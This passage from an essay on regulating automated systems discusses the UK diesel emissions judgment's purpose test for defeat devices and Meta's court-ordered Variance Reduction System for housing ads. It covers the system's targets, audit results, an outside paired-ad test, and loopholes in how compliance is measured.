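The definitions of clean software depend only on behavior, but the legal test may also depend on intent. In July 2026, judges in London ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against diesel carmakers. According to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, a prohibited device must have the purpose of making emissions controls work better in the test than in ordinary driving. Proof that the controls work less well outside the test isn't enough.

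The court rejected most of the allegations but ruled against particular strategies in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. Under a different reading of the law, it would have found more prohibited devices, including at least one in each lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed. In October the court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

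A purpose test is reasonable because engines need different settings in different conditions, and a rule based only on effects could punish a carmaker for protecting an engine. But the test puts a heavy burden on outsiders. The court said that paper analysis would usually be insufficient without test data, and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on emissions was entirely satisfactory.

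Both sides accepted that the limits for the official test did not apply to these cars on the road. A legislature can avoid this problem in a grid mandate by applying the limit to every hour and place it wants to cover. The auditor then has to show only that emissions exceeded the limit, not why.

### Meta's settlement on housing ads

Outside the energy industry, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already had to add a legal aim to a running optimizer and report on it. Meta holds an automatic auction each time it can show a user an ad. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a term for the ad's quality. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that this system showed housing ads to different groups unequally, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled.

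The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System. The software compares the people who see a housing ad with its eligible audience, which means all users who fit the advertiser's choices and saw any ad on Meta in the previous 30 days. It then raises or lowers the bid on the advertiser's behalf to bring the two closer. The gap, which the settlement calls variance, is:

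variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

Both shares are based on views rather than people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and men receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta uses the sex users report and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

The targets apply to the share of housing ads whose variance stays under a threshold. The table compares these targets with the May to August 2024 results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

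| Variance no more than | Target, ads with 300 views or more | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement excludes firms that had already worked for either side on the matter. Guidehouse recalculated every figure from totals for each ad that Meta had supplied and found no difference from Meta's results. This confirms the arithmetic but not the data, as with the consultancy that recalculated the cost of skipped units in Britain.

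Because it had no data on individual users, Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset to test the calculation. The results were sensitive to how confident the software must be before it assigns a user to a racial group. Guidehouse judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. It also found that Meta's figures omit some views, such as those in areas with too few residents to estimate race, but not enough to change the verdict.

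If Meta had missed a target, it would at first have had only to explain the cause and propose a remedy. The formal dispute procedure would have become available after two failed periods in a row. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight would run through 27 June 2026.

### An outside test of the same system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without access to Meta's data. They bought pairs of ads that were identical except that they declared one to be about housing, which switches the system on. The ads were actually for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. The two ads in a pair went to separate random audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The researchers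 ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget.

The system did what the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, and below 10% in all of them with it, including 15 below 5%. This evidence is partly circular because the researchers could not see the eligible audience's makeup and estimated it by averaging across the ads that the system had adjusted. But the raw shares also suggest that the system worked. Black users received 60% to 65% of the views of the undeclared hair-product ad, and 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as housing.

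The reviewer's reports don't include costs, but the paired ads showed that with the system on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, and the variance fell because the drop was larger for the better-served group.

Imana and colleagues also compared the system with a simple alternative, splitting each budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate ad for each group. In nearly every comparison for each group, this reached more people than Meta's system for the same money, so Meta's system was probably not on the trade-off curve, in the sense used for dispatch. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, so a regulator would still have to check the variance. Meta would also have to split the budgets itself, because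 the settlement bars advertisers from targeting housing ads by race or sex.

Meta could also meet the targets without changing much for most viewers. Repeat views count toward variance, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly split. The targets also count ads rather than views, so a campaign with a million views counts the same as one with a thousand. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views unadjusted. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta does this, and they could not have detected it with their $20 ads.

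The same loophole would appear in a rule requiring a grid to meet an emissions limit in 81% of hours. If the grid emits 580 t in each exempt hour and 200 t in each of the others, the exempt 19% of hours produce 40% of the emissions, all of which a limit on total tonnes would count.

In 2023, Meta extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president for civil rights, called this "another important step" for fairness in its advertising in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, Black users received 55% to 60% of the views, close to the result without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered one ad and three audiences. Meta broke no rule, because it had not promised to meet the housing targets for these ads, but an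 employer could not have learned from the announcement that the system works less well for them. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish its targets for employment and credit ads.
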